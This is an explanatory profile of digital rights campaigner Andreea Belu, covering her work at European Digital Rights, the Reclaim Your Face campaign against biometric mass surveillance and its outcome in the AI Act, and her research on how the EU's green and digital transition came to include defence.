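# Andreea Belu: career, campaigns and public views on surveillance and technology

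## Who is Andreea Belu, and what has she done at European Digital Rights?

Andreea Belu is a Romanian digital rights campaigner and Head of Campaigns and Communications at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of organisations that work on privacy, surveillance, free expression and the power of technology companies. EDRi's *Our Team* page still listed her in that post on 30 July 2026. Her public work centres on two subjects. One is Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against biometric mass surveillance, meaning the indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted use of face recognition and similar techniques in publicly accessible spaces. The other is how EU talk of a green and digital transition came to include defence, which she researched on a Green Web fellowship.

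Most public information about her career comes from short biographies that EDRi, conferences and magazines published, and she probably supplied much of the text herself. The biographies agree on the outline but differ on some details.

### How EDRi works

EDRi dates from 2002. Joe McNamee opened its Brussels office around 2009, and by the time he was preparing to hand over in 2018, the network had 39 organisations, most of them run by volunteers (EDRi, 2018). It has since grown, and EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* lists 47 full members, 12 affiliates and 9 observers. They range from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, to the Electronic Frontier Foundation in the United States. The Romanian member is the Association for Technology and Internet.

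The Brussels office coordinates the network's work on EU law and leads the lobbying there. Members contribute to that work and pursue their own priorities at home. In some areas, such as militarisation and the shift of essential services online, members take the lead and the office mostly learns from them. Members also bring most of the lawsuits and run most of the national campaigns.

For example, in 2025 the European Commission consulted the public on data retention laws, which oblige telecoms companies to keep records of their customers' communications. The Brussels office sent in a submission and wrote a guide to help people answer the consultation's questions. The German member Digitale Gesellschaft translated the guide and featured the subject at its regular public evening, and EDRi credits these efforts with getting more than 1,000 people in Germany to take part. In Switzerland, meanwhile,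 the member Digitale Gesellschaft Schweiz won a court ruling that the Swiss intelligence service's monitoring of cross-border internet traffic was unlawful, although the service has five years to comply.

A head of campaigns in a network like this has no authority over anyone outside the office. The members are independent organisations, some without staff, that deal with their own governments. In practice, the job is to give them a common message, material they can translate and tools a small group can use, and to run the campaigns that only make sense at EU level.

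### From Copenhagen to Brussels

Belu took her master's degree at Copenhagen Business School. *Andreea Belu*, her 2019 speaker page for re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society, lists the degree as business administration and philosophy. EDRi's *Our Team* listed it as business and philosophy in October 2020 and now lists it as business, politics and philosophy. All three appear to describe the same degree. The re:publica biography includes a joke that she started writing about the practices of business instead of doing business.

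She began in the Danish privacy scene, where she co-founded an NGO called OptIn4Privacy (Oi4P) and directed its board. She also worked for a Danish start-up in privacy-enhancing technology, meaning tools that let people use a service while revealing less about themselves. The company's name does not appear in any of the biographies.

The other Danish organisation on her CV is DataEthics.eu, which re:publica calls a "think-do-tank". DataEthics describes itself as a voluntary association with a limited budget, interested mainly in the ethics of AI and of data processing more generally. Belu's role there was probably modest. In 2020 EDRi wrote that she had "interviewed for" the organisation, which most likely means that she conducted interviews for its website. A DataEthics piece on Gregoire Marino, then Head of Trust and Safety at the period-tracking app Clue, carries a photograph credited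 to Andreea M. Belu, which fits that reading. It is less certain that she also wrote the piece.

By the 2019 re:publica conference, where she was listed for a meetup in English, Belu was EDRi's campaigns and communications manager. Claire Fernandez had become executive director on 19 November 2018, according to EDRi's *Welcoming our new Executive Director Claire Fernandez!* (2018), so Belu was at EDRi for nearly all of Fernandez's tenure. Belu still had the same title in September 2021, according to an archived copy of EDRi's *Our Team*. EDRi later made her head of the department, and by 2025 she sat on its three-person management team.

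### The job

EDRi's descriptions of her work have changed more in tone than in substance. In 2020 EDRi said her "life goal" was to make its work "chewable & digestible for the wide public". It also said that she was in charge of developing the network's campaign infrastructure and often helped to organise events. In its drier current description, EDRi says she develops one strategy for the network's public campaigns and another for communicating its policy work, and builds up the members' capacity to campaign and communicate. It also makes her responsible for ensuring that each piece of communication suits its audience. This matters because EDRi has to address both legal specialists in the European Parliament and people who have never heard of the laws in question.

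shado's *Andreea Belu*, an author biography in an online magazine she joined as a contributor in August 2021, has her managing EDRi's public mobilisation. It adds that she reads about moral judgement and about what divides and unites people.

A project from Belu's early years at EDRi helps clarify the vague phrase "campaign infrastructure". After two summits for campaigners from the member organisations and several calls, the Brussels office began work on a campaign prototype, a template that members could use to run simple campaigns in their own countries while raising money. EDRi's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) credits the prototype to the office as a whole, but Belu very likely worked on it, because re:publica described her job that same year as building the network's capacity for campaigns.

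Her department has grown along with the office. In September 2020 the Brussels office had 11 staff. A month later the staff page listed three people in communications and campaigns: Belu, senior communications and media manager Gail Rego, and an intern. In July 2021, while Reclaim Your Face was collecting signatures, EDRi (2021) announced that it had hired Maria Belén Luna Sanz as a campaigns officer to build coalitions around the network's flagship campaigns and develop their websites and social media. By April 2026 the office had 20 staff. Belu's department had six, including her, and only the policy team, with seven, was larger.

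These numbers are small for a body that tries to be heard across the EU, and the pay is modest too. EDRi advertised a job for a communications and media officer, reporting to the Head of Campaigns and Communications, at 3,585 euros a month before tax for a four-day week.

The department's work includes events. In October 2024, 41 civil society organisations attended the Tech & Society Summit. *Defending Online Rights and Freedoms*, an account of EDRi's work by the MacArthur Foundation, a funder of EDRi, presents the summit as a counterweight to industry voices. Brian Donnelly, the campaigns officer in Belu's department, took part.

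The event most closely tied to Belu is Privacy Camp, EDRi's annual conference in Brussels. EDRi says she led its content committee, which is responsible for the programme, for six years. The conference brings together campaigners, academics, regulators and politicians, and EDRi organises it with several universities and other partners. Its largest contributor is the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Companies that sell privacy products, such as NordVPN and Surfshark, also support the conference.

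The seventh Privacy Camp, in January 2019, drew just over 230 people. The thirteenth, on 30 September 2025, drew more than 370 in person and more than 550 online, the highest attendance so far. Over nine hours it offered 20 panels and workshops on resilience and resistance in a time of deregulation and authoritarianism. EDRi complained that techno-solutionism, the treatment of social problems as if technology alone could solve them, was reaching new heights and that governments were turning to technology for austerity and militarisation. This is close to Belu's own interests. SICT Doctoral School's *Andreea Belu* announces a talk by her on how techno-solutionism helped to militarise the EU's green agenda. She may not have chosen the Privacy Camp theme, since a committee sets the programme and many people at EDRi share the concern.

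### A new strategy and six months without a director

In 2025 EDRi replaced both its long-term strategy and its executive director.

The network works to multi-year plans. For the 2020-2024 plan, it held more than 50 consultations, ran two member surveys and organised a workshop at its General Assembly, the yearly meeting where members make the network's main decisions. The process for 2025-2030 was similar. After a year of preparation, members and the Brussels office drafted the plan between January and May 2025. EDRi says they jointly did significant primary and secondary research. The draft went through four rounds of feedback, with one-to-one meetings and drop-in sessions in between.

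By the end, 75% of members and affiliates had given feedback. That is a high rate for a network in which many groups have few or no paid staff, though it doesn't measure how many agreed. The General Assembly adopted the strategy in Paris in May 2025, at a meeting of 85 people hosted by the French member La Quadrature du Net.

The strategy has five objectives:

- to resist surveillance and control, and to put forward an idea of safety that rests on care and on rights;
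- to strengthen democratic accountability, expression and participation;
- to counter the dominance of the technology giants and promote alternatives in the public interest;
- to keep the network itself resilient and build solidarity among civil society groups;
- to contribute to systemic change for "safe and just spaces in Europe and beyond".

The first three cover areas where EDRi already had policy staff. The last is much broader and harder to test, and reflects the network's decision to treat digital rights as part of a wider struggle for social justice. The strategy is also EDRi's first to adopt an explicitly decolonial outlook and to include plausible scenarios for the next five years, which EDRi can compare with events as they happen.

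Fernandez left in June 2025, as EDRi had planned. The General Assembly had already chosen Amber Sinha, a former executive director of the Centre for Internet and Society in India, to succeed her, but Sinha could only start in December. Until then, the management team of Belu, Ella Jakubowska and Vanessa Buvens led the organisation. Jakubowska had been Head of Policy since February 2024, when EDRi (2024) announced her appointment, and Buvens ran membership and community. The three worked closely with Jean Duclos, the senior finance officer, and two board members, Alyna Smith and the board's president, Andrej Petrovski.

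The new strategy took effect during those same months, so the three of them were the first to put it into practice. They explained it to funders and partners, attended civil society and political forums where people were questioning the usual theories of change (accounts of how a campaign's actions are supposed to lead to its results), and drew up a plan for adapting EDRi's own. With the Staff Committee, they also kept the office running and held a staff retreat in September and consultations on models of shared leadership. EDRi says the team managed the transition "deftly", but this is its own assessment, in a report for which Sinha wrote the opening. The office did keep up a heavy public programme through the autumn, mostly on one set of proposals from the European Commission.

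### The Digital Omnibus and the poster campaign

In the EU, an omnibus is a single proposal that amends several laws at once. Ursula von der Leyen's Commission has made these packages a main tool of what it calls simplification. It argues that Europe's rules burden companies too heavily and make them less competitive.

The Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025 applied this approach to digital law. It covered the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law; the ePrivacy rules, which protect the confidentiality of communications and govern cookies; and the AI Act, which the EU had adopted only the year before. Among other things, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

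EDRi argues that the omnibus format cuts democratic scrutiny short and sidelines civil society while giving industry more influence. It also objects to the content, partly because many of the EU's digital laws are still in the early stages of taking effect. EDRi thinks the Commission should give them time and resources to work before reopening them. The two sides disagree about what the rules are for, with the Commission focusing on compliance costs and EDRi on who loses protection when those costs are cut. A single amendment can both lower costs and weaken protection, so the argument tends to come down to particular clauses.

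The opposition had been building all year. EDRi co-led a broad coalition against deregulation, and 470 organisations, including trade unions, signed its joint letter. In October EDRi hosted a two-day summit where more than 100 delegates worked on a common strategy and narrative. When a draft of the Digital Omnibus leaked, EDRi got more than 130 organisations to call on the Commission to leave the core protections alone. The Commission published the package anyway, with what EDRi considers only minor improvements.

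The posters then went up all over the EU quarter of Brussels, and trucks carried billboards past the front of the Commission's building. EDRi ran the campaign with Avaaz and WeMove, which organise mass online petitions, and People vs Big Tech, a coalition against the power of the large platforms. They addressed von der Leyen by name and urged her to fight for Europe and not for tech billionaires backed by Donald Trump. In a video for a campaign called "Stand up Ursula", the activist and influencer Chloé Mikolajczak asked people on the street in Brussels whose interests should steer the EU's technology rules. The partners also wanted to influence a second decision, in the Commission's case over Google's monopoly in advertising technology.

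The message left out almost everything technical. The posters didn't explain what the Omnibus changed in the GDPR, so passers-by couldn't use them to judge whether a particular amendment was reasonable. They presented a choice between two sides and named the politician who had to make it. Campaigns often give up detail for a simple message, and this is hard to avoid when a package amends several dense laws at once. EDRi published separate analyses of the amendments with dozens of members and affiliates, and newspapers including *The Guardian* and *El País* quoted EDRi in their coverage.

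EDRi presents the posters as a joint action and credits no one in particular. But they fell within Belu's responsibilities, since she sets the strategy for public campaigns, and she was one of the three people leading the organisation that month.

The posters came too late to stop publication and could only influence the legislative process that followed. The Commission can propose laws but not pass them, so the package needed the agreement of the European Parliament and of the member states' governments in the Council. At least one part, which EDRi had reason to like, was still pending in mid-2026. The Omnibus would add an Article 88b to the GDPR, which would let people set their privacy choices once, in a browser or a phone, and require websites and apps to respect them. In June 2026, EDRi's *Privacy Signals* (2026), a guide for the general public, still described the article as a new proposal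 and presented it as a way to avoid refusing tracking "service by service, setting by setting, banner by banner".

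## What did the Reclaim Your Face campaign demand, what did Belu argue, and what came of it?

Reclaim Your Face asked the EU to outlaw biometric mass surveillance. The campaign started in November 2020, five months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and soon focused on shaping that law. Its formal petition collected less than a tenth of the signatures it needed. The final AI Act still banned live face recognition by police, though with exceptions the campaign had opposed.

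### How a camera identifies a passer-by

A camera captures an image, and software finds any faces in it. The software turns each face into a template, a list of numbers describing it. York University gives the distance between the eyes as an example of what a system measures, although in modern systems a neural network derives the useful features from large sets of training photographs. The software then compares the template with stored ones, such as those of people on a police watchlist, and scores how similar they are. If a score passes a threshold the operator chose, the system reports a match.

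A low threshold catches more of the people the police are looking for but also wrongly flags more people. Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and the system wrongly flags one in 1,000. The police would get 100 false alerts and perhaps only a handful of real ones.

Face unlock on a phone uses the same method, but it checks one face against one template, and the owner has agreed to it. A camera in a station has to process everyone who walks past, including people nobody is looking for.

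In real-time use, all this happens while the person is still nearby, so officers can stop them. Later use, which the AI Act calls "post" identification, starts from a recording. Jakubowska, Maryam and Mahmoudi (2023) describe a French case in which investigators ran face recognition on security footage of a 2019 burglary at a logistics company. Police using this method don't need to know in advance whom they want, and they can identify people in footage of a demonstration weeks afterwards.

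### The petition

About a dozen human rights groups launched the campaign, according to Digital Watch's *European NGOs launch ‘Reclaim Your Face’ campaign against facial recognition*. They wanted a ban on biometric mass surveillance and wanted authorities and companies to disclose their use of face recognition and the reasons for it.

The campaign's main tool was a European Citizens' Initiative (ECI), a formal petition to the European Commission. If an ECI gathers a million signatures from at least seven member states, the Commission has six months to react, as Wahl (2021) explains in *Commission Admits Initiative against Biometric Mass Surveillance*. The Commission doesn't have to propose the law the signatories want.

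The organisers' first draft asked for a new law, a Commission recommendation, legal action against member states and a programme of research. Because an ECI can only request a law, they cut the text down, and the Commission registered it on 7 January 2021. The registered version, reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.1.2021 on the request for registration* (2021), covers public bodies and private companies, as well as trials of the technology.

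The text is less absolute than the campaign's slogans. It calls for a ban on "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted" uses, and on systems insofar as they can lead to unnecessary or disproportionate interference with people's rights. This wording left room for much of the later argument over exceptions. A police force could argue that a search for one named terrorist, with a judge's permission, is neither arbitrary nor disproportionate, and the campaign would answer that the cameras still scan everyone else.

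Reclaim Your Face's *Statement of Support Form for the European Citizens' Initiative* (2021) gives the signature collection period as 17 February 2021 to 1 August 2022. An ECI normally gets 12 months, but the EU extended deadlines during the pandemic. The coalition grew from 39 organisations when signing opened, according to EDRi, to 76 when it closed.

The final count was 78,092 signatures, or 7.8% of the million. The campaign's *How do we make a change?* and citizens-initiative.eu's list of every registered initiative, *Ongoing ECIs* (2026), both give this number. Almost 30,000 of the signatures came from Germany, where the Chaos Computer Club and two other EDRi members led the campaign.

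This is a middling result for an ECI. Among others that closed the same day, Right to Cure got about 254,000 signatures and Green Garden Roof Tops got 3,192. ECIs on digital subjects can reach a million, as Stop Destroying Videogames later did with more than 1.4 million.

In *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), the campaign says it refused to use targeted advertising on social media, which it regards as a form of surveillance. Instead, it relied on partners' newsletters and, once the pandemic allowed, trained more than 80 volunteers to collect signatures on paper. It says that all six initiatives that had reached the threshold used targeted advertising on social media.

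The campaign probably did lose signatures because of the refusal, but the ECI procedure has its own obstacles. In a survey for the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2023)787* (2023), organisers often mentioned people's reluctance to hand over personal data. In 18 member states the form requires an identity document number, which is awkward to ask of people who are signing because they worry about surveillance.

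### Belu's part in the campaign

EDRi co-led the coalition, and Belu was its campaigns and communications manager throughout the signature drive. She probably played a large part in running the drive, but the campaign's closing account doesn't credit any EDRi employee by name. She was not one of the petition's official contacts, who were Diego Naranjo and Riccardo Coluccini.

Ella Jakubowska, later EDRi's Head of Policy, was the best-known voice on policy and led EDRi's advocacy on face recognition for years. Statewatch's *New campaign demands EU-wide ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* quotes an interview she gave Politico at the launch. Sarah Chander, also of EDRi, challenged the AI Act proposal in the press. Belu wrote and spoke mainly for people who didn't keep up with EU law.

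Belu and Harmit Kambo of Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, looked into whether a pattern printed on a Covid mask could defeat face recognition. They describe the attempt in *Can a COVID-19 face mask protect you from facial recognition technology too?* They first considered black and white shapes that would stop the software from detecting a face, but decided that detection had become too good. They then considered warped facial features in odd colours, which might lower the match score. But every system works differently and most are secret, so they couldn't tell whether any design would work.

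They were right to be cautious. When the US standards agency NIST tested pre-pandemic algorithms on masked faces in 2020, error rates ranged from 5% to 50%, according to EPIC's *NIST Study Finds Masks Undermine Face Recognition Accuracy*. Masks gave some protection against some systems, but developers were already adapting their software to them.

Belu and Kambo had the mask made anyway, as a symbol. They concluded that people shouldn't have to disguise themselves to stay anonymous and that governments should ban the practice instead. Belu discussed the project and the petition on Privacy International's podcast *Evading facial recognition*. Her later talks have mostly been about the green and digital transition.

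### The essay in shado

Her fullest statement on surveillance is *The dangers of Biometric Mass Surveillance #ReclaimYourFace*, an essay for shado magazine. It is undated, but she mentions a Hungarian anti-LGBTQ law from June 2021 as recent, so she probably wrote it that summer or autumn.

Belu starts with the long history of governments using people's bodies to classify and persecute them, citing racial oppression in the United States and South Africa and the Nazis' measurement of noses and heads. Physiognomists claimed to read character from the face, and phrenologists from the skull. Belu thinks companies and governments revive these ideas when they use today's systems to infer a person's gender, sexual orientation or dangerousness. She argues that the harm falls mostly on groups that already suffer discrimination, and that the cameras frighten people away from protests. She therefore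 wants a ban, and spends little time on whether strict rules could make the technology acceptable.

The comparison with physiognomy fits only part of what the campaign wanted to ban. It fits software that guesses someone's sexual orientation, which is meant to detect an inner trait from outward appearance, but not software that matches a face to a passport photograph, which infers nothing about character. Reclaim Your Face's *Secretive. Unlawful. Inhumane* classes both as biometric mass surveillance, and Belu switches between them without saying so.

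This leads her into a mistake. She writes that face recognition has been proven to judge Black faces as angrier and more threatening than white ones, that police departments in Europe have adopted it, and that it has caused wrongful arrests. The first claim probably rests on a 2018 study by Lauren Rhue, who ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial programs for reading emotions. One of them rated Black players as angrier than white players with similar smiles. But the wrongful arrests known at the time, such as that of Robert Williams in Detroit, happened in the United States, and they were caused by identification software matching the wrong man, not by software misreading emotions.

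There is better evidence of racial bias in identification. In 2019 NIST found that false positives were up to 100 times more likely for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The gap varied greatly between algorithms, though, and was small in some of the most accurate. The technology has also improved a lot since then. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its live cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts. Eight of the ten people misidentified were Black, which is worrying, although ten cases are too few to prove much.

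Other systems still do badly. In December 2025 the British government published tests of the software that police use to search custody photographs. At one setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Belu's general point about bias holds for some systems that police use today, but whether it holds depends heavily on the algorithm and the threshold.

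She was right about protest. She mentions Moscow, where police used cameras to find people who had attended rallies. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in the case of Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist. The police appear to have identified him from pictures online and then located him with live face recognition, so his case involved both retrospective and real-time use.

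### Would a perfect system be acceptable?

If face recognition never made a mistake, the arguments about wrongful arrest and unequal error rates would disappear. A large part of Belu's case would remain, because it concerns the power that identification gives to whoever controls the cameras. The Moscow police, for example, had the right man. A government that wants to persecute a minority would find an accurate system more useful than an inaccurate one.

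Belu's complaint about over-policing would also apply to a flawless algorithm, because the police decide where to put the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist, and they could still use it only in immigrant neighbourhoods. Her objection that the cameras turn everyone into a potential suspect would still apply too. Jakubowska put this more sharply in a statement carried by EUbusiness, which said that each person is "treated as suspicious until ‘proven’ innocent".

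Some of these arguments support strict rules as much as a ban. Gabrielli, in *The Use of Facial Recognition Technologies in the Context of Peaceful Protest*, links the risk of abuse to "the absence of adequate safeguards", which suggests that good safeguards would reduce it. To justify a ban on this basis, Belu also needs to claim that safeguards will fail or that scanning everyone is wrong even when they work. The essay implies both but doesn't argue for either at length.

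### The case for exceptions

The Commission wanted to let police use live face recognition to look for missing children and wanted criminals and to respond to terrorist attacks, as Tech Observer's *Facial recognition biggest threat to individuals’ private lives, data protection* reported. Pressure for this was strong after recent attacks in France and Austria, which led the Commission to bring forward a new counter-terrorism agenda in December 2020, a month after the campaign began. ARTICLE 19, EDRi and the Italian group Hermes responded by asking the Commission not to expand biometric surveillance in cities.

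The case for exceptions is easy to understand when, for example, a child has been abducted, because an hour may matter and no officer can compare thousands of faces with a photograph. A judge can limit the search to one person, one area and a few hours. London police also credited live systems with 962 arrests in the same year, which suggests that the systems can produce results.

Critics reply that even rare use requires permanent equipment. In *Will facial recognition cameras soon be everywhere in public spaces*, Van Brakel concedes that the cameras won't always be running under the Commission's guidelines, but says that once a country has passed the necessary law, police can install the infrastructure widely. A later government could then extend its use by changing a few words in a law.

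Catherine Jasserand, a legal scholar, raised a different objection at an event covered in Biometric Update's *Facial recognition use in public spaces under the microscope in EAB event*. She said the impact assessments for the AI Act had failed to show that public face recognition was necessary or effective, or that there were no alternatives. This objection is harder to dismiss than a general warning about slippery slopes, because supporters of the exceptions ought to have such evidence. Arrest totals alone don't provide it, since police might have caught many of the same people by ordinary means.

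Hungary has since given the critics an example. In 2025 its parliament restricted Pride marches and extended face recognition to minor offences, going far beyond searches for missing children and terrorists. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) says the changes enabled the use of face recognition against peaceful assemblies, and an analysis published by EDRi argues that the Hungarian rules violate the AI Act.

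### Belu's four criticisms and the final AI Act

In the shado essay, Belu criticised the Commission's 2021 proposal for its vague wording and broad exceptions, and for banning only real-time use by the police. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its ban has applied since February 2025. The ban forbids police to use real-time remote biometric identification, which matches people at a distance against a database, in publicly accessible spaces. Police may still use it to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to locate suspects in serious crimes.

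The wording improved between the proposal and the Act. The proposal borrowed a list of 32 offences from the rules on European arrest warrants, while the Act has its own list of 16 and requires a maximum sentence of at least four years. The Act also makes clear that police can't avoid the ban by adding a short delay. But it still allows an exception for a "foreseeable" terrorist threat, a term that is open to wide interpretation.

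The three exceptions remained, with more conditions. Police need permission from a judge or an independent authority, as they would have under the proposal, and in an emergency they must now request it within 24 hours. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights first. No exception applies in a country until it passes its own law allowing it, so the full ban holds in countries without one.

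Belu's complaint about coverage still applies to identification. This ban doesn't cover a supermarket that scans its customers' faces, although the GDPR restricts what the shop can do. However, the Act also forbids both companies and public bodies from using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions or sexual orientation, and it bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools. These rules cover much of what she called a revival of physiognomy, but they don't stop the software that she says misgenders trans people, because gender isn't on the list.

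Her fourth criticism has held up best. The Act permits later identification as a high-risk use. Police generally need authorisation within 48 hours, and they can't run untargeted searches with no link to a crime or a missing person. These conditions were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying them in the Digital Omnibus. The real-time ban may not protect marchers if Hungarian police identify them from photographs the following day. AlgorithmWatch's petition *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now* describes the Act as prohibiting face recognition in public spaces for surveillance purposes, which leaves out both the exceptions and later identification.

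The Czech government approved a plan to legalise automated face recognition at international airports. Reclaim Your Face reported criticism from Iuridicum Remedium, EDRi's Czech member, that virtually anyone could come under surveillance. In Italy, a proposed decree on retrospective face recognition by police may conflict with the Act, according to eCrime's *Baratto*.

Belu also wrote about Clearview AI, an American company that has collected billions of photographs from the internet and sells searches of them. She predicted that Clearview's databases would be "completely ok to be used by the police" because the proposal banned only real-time use. This was wrong even in 2021, because EU data protection law already applied. The Swedish regulator had fined the country's police for using Clearview in February 2021. France found the company in breach of privacy law that December, and Italy fined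 it 20 million euros in March 2022.

The final Act adds a ban on AI systems that build or expand face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or security footage, which closely describes Clearview's business. The ban targets building the database, so data protection law remains the more direct obstacle to police searches of photographs that someone has already collected. Enforcement against a foreign company is also slow. In Britain, a tribunal overturned the regulator's 2022 sanction against Clearview, as Gikay notes in *What is the EU doing on AI facial-scraping recognition*, and the regulator won its appeal only in October 2025.

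### What the campaign can take credit for

When the petition closed, Reclaim Your Face published a long list of successes. The best supported are those where a member of the coalition filed a complaint and an authority acted on it. Coluccini and several Italian groups complained about Clearview before Italy fined the company. In Greece, Homo Digitalis filed a complaint in May 2021, and the regulator fined Clearview 20 million euros in July 2022. In Karlsruhe, the local Chaos Computer Club chapter complained about a plan for cameras that would analyse the behaviour of passers-by, and the authorities then dropped the plan.

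The campaign's role in other items is more doubtful. Serbia withdrew a draft law on biometric video surveillance in September 2021, but the SHARE Foundation had then been fighting Belgrade's cameras for two and a half years, starting before Reclaim Your Face existed. The list also includes an Italian fine against Bocconi University over exam-monitoring software, but doesn't mention anything the campaign did to bring it about. In November 2021 the new German government promised to rule out biometric recognition in public, and Reclaim Your Face called this a success because the promise echoed its demands. The campaign's German members had organised more than 14 events and may have helped, but the similarity between the promise and the demands doesn't show how much.

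The same caution applies to the European Data Protection Supervisor, who joined the call for a ban in June 2021. The Supervisor had been asking for a moratorium before the Commission published its proposal.

The campaign's influence was probably greatest in the European Parliament. Campaigners met the members working on the AI Act and delivered an open letter from 53 organisations. In May 2022 both lead negotiators publicly supported a ban. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for a total ban on live face recognition in public spaces, as Jakubowska (2023) recounts in *The EU wants to make facial recognition history*. The member states' governments wanted a narrower ban, and the negotiated law is much closer to the Commission's original proposal than to the Parliament's vote.

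## What did her research on the EU's green and digital transition find?

Belu concluded that EU leaders changed how they justified the "twin transition", the idea that digitalisation and environmental sustainability reinforce each other. In 2021 they presented it mainly as a way to recover from the pandemic. By 2023 they were citing Chinese competition, scarce raw materials and defence. She has fairly good evidence for this change in language. An article she later co-wrote also claims that climate money is going to the military, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

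### The EU's case for going green and digital together

Ursula von der Leyen used the phrase in her inaugural speech as Commission president in 2019. She wanted the two changes to "strengthen our own industrial base", so industrial policy was part of the idea from the beginning.

The fullest official account is the European Commission's *Twinning the green and digital transitions in the new geopolitical context* (2022). Much of it covers how better measurement could prevent waste. Sensors can show farmers where they need less water or pesticide. A smart grid can shift electricity use to hours with plenty of wind or sun. Engineers can test changes to a building on a digital twin, a virtual copy, before altering the real one. Wind and solar power can in turn run data centres.

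The Commission also warned that digital technology already used 5-9% of the world's electricity and would use more unless it became more efficient. It said the EU depended on China and other countries for some raw materials even more than on Russia for fossil fuels, and that the EU's clean energy goals would raise its use of lithium by 3,500%. The Commission also admitted that higher defence spending might affect budgets set aside for the twin transition.

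### The fellowship and the first post

Belu did this research as a fellow of the Green Web Foundation, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns for a fossil-free internet. The foundation chose five fellows from nearly 4,500 applicants, according to its *Meet our Green Web Fellows 2024*. The programme ran from December 2023 to May 2024. The call for applications, reposted by fundsforNGOs, offered 6,000 euros for half a day's work a week. That comes to about 13 working days in total, though Belu kept working on the subject afterwards.

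Belu planned to map the main techno-solutionist stories about the climate emergency in the EU and Latin America, according to her fellowship profile. She modelled the project on a 2020 paper by Lamb and colleagues that sorted arguments for delaying climate action into types. One type is technological optimism, the belief that new technology will make disruptive change unnecessary. Belu equates this with techno-solutionism. She has in mind entrepreneurs who look for a problem to fit their product, and politicians who buy the product to appear active.

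In her first post, *Who benefits?*, published on 5 February 2024, Belu found it odd that the EU was suddenly very interested in Latin America, with a Mercosur trade deal under discussion and new memoranda on raw materials with Argentina and Chile. She also found it odd that the EU was promoting a green and digital transition in the middle of a security crisis. She suspected that politicians wanted digital technology for security reasons but presented it as "digitalisation in the service of the planet" because that was easier to sell to voters. She asked whose natural resources would go into the technology and what would happen to the communities living near the mines.

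Belu claims in one heading that Latin American materials will go into Europe's military technology, not its green technology. Her evidence is a 2023 EU list of ten critical technologies, four of which the EU considered high-risk: advanced semiconductors, artificial intelligence, quantum technology and biotechnology. All four have military uses. But the EU drew up the list to assess risks to its economic security, and hospitals and car makers also need semiconductors. Lithium, the best-known of the minerals in question, goes mostly into batteries.

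Belu never really answered her questions about Latin America, and her later posts mention the region only in passing. Others are more hopeful about the agreements. EPC's *EU–Latin America green partnerships* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, argues that they can bring investment and industry to the region if they do more than secure resources for Europe. Checking this would require data on wages, water supplies and tax revenue in the mining areas, which a study of European speeches can't provide.

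### Who drove the coverage?

In April 2024 Belu published *4 years of “twin transition” in the online press*, her media study of where coverage of the twin transition came from between 2019 and 2023. She used Meltwater, a commercial monitoring tool that collects more than three million articles a day.

She ran three searches, which paired the twin transition with the EU in general, the Commission and the Parliament in turn. She ran each search across all online news and then across a narrower list of outlets. The Green Web Foundation's *Media monitoring with Meltwater* explains how she made the list. She chose Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland for their size and for how much people there read and trust online news. She added Britain and the United States because journalists in Brussels follow the English-language press closely. The list also included news agencies, business outlets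 and specialists in EU affairs such as Politico Europe and Euractiv.

In all, the analysis covered more than 400 articles, op-eds and press releases. Belu also counted the Commission's press releases and the Parliament's speeches on the subject:

| Year | Commission press releases | Parliament speeches |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 18 | 66 |
| 2021 | 43 | 56 |
| 2022 | 20 | 54 |
| 2023 | 20 | 31 |

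Belu found that the Commission drove most of the coverage, even though the Parliament's total is about twice the Commission's (209 against 103). The timing supports her finding. The Parliament gave the most speeches in 2020, when the press paid little attention. The first clear spike in coverage came on 19 March 2021, around a Commission announcement about clean digital technology.

The two columns measure different things, though. The Commission writes press releases for journalists, usually to announce funding or a new law. A speech in Parliament may be one member talking for a minute, and the next speaker may disagree. The Commission's column also leaves out speeches by its own commissioners, which Belu relies on heavily for 2022. It would be fairer to compare the same type of document from each institution.

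Her searches probably favour the Commission as well. The Commission proposes the EU's laws, so reporters name it in almost any article about a new law, including critical articles. Belu's conclusion is still plausible, because she also read the coverage from the busiest periods and found that reporters adopted new terms as the Commission introduced them.

In March 2021, for example, the news was about 26 technology executives who had promised to cut their companies' emissions. Critical raw materials first appeared that June, in coverage of a partnership with Canada. In May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Commission vice-president Maroš Šefčovič called for "a more geopolitical perspective" on the twin transition. That September, von der Leyen said that lithium and rare earths would soon be more important than oil and gas. Thierry Breton, the internal market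 commissioner, whose responsibilities included the defence industry, quoted her the same day in *Critical Raw Materials Act* (2022).

Belu adds that the social side of the twin transition was "completely absent", apart from references to the social market economy. This is an overstatement, at least for official documents. In its 2022 report, the Commission discusses job losses and the costs for poorer households, and says that the transitions "will be fair or will not be". The press may well have ignored that part of the report.

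### How defence came in

For *Twin transition*, which she published later in 2024, Belu did desk research and interviewed or corresponded with eleven people from EU politics, civil society and universities. She doesn't name them or say which points came from them, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed.

Her explanation depends on the terms "strategic autonomy", meaning the EU's ability to act without relying too much on others, and "economic security", meaning protection against supply shocks and against rivals who use trade as a weapon. Belu argues that because both terms can apply to solar panels as well as missiles, they allowed a debate about green technology to move into the military domain.

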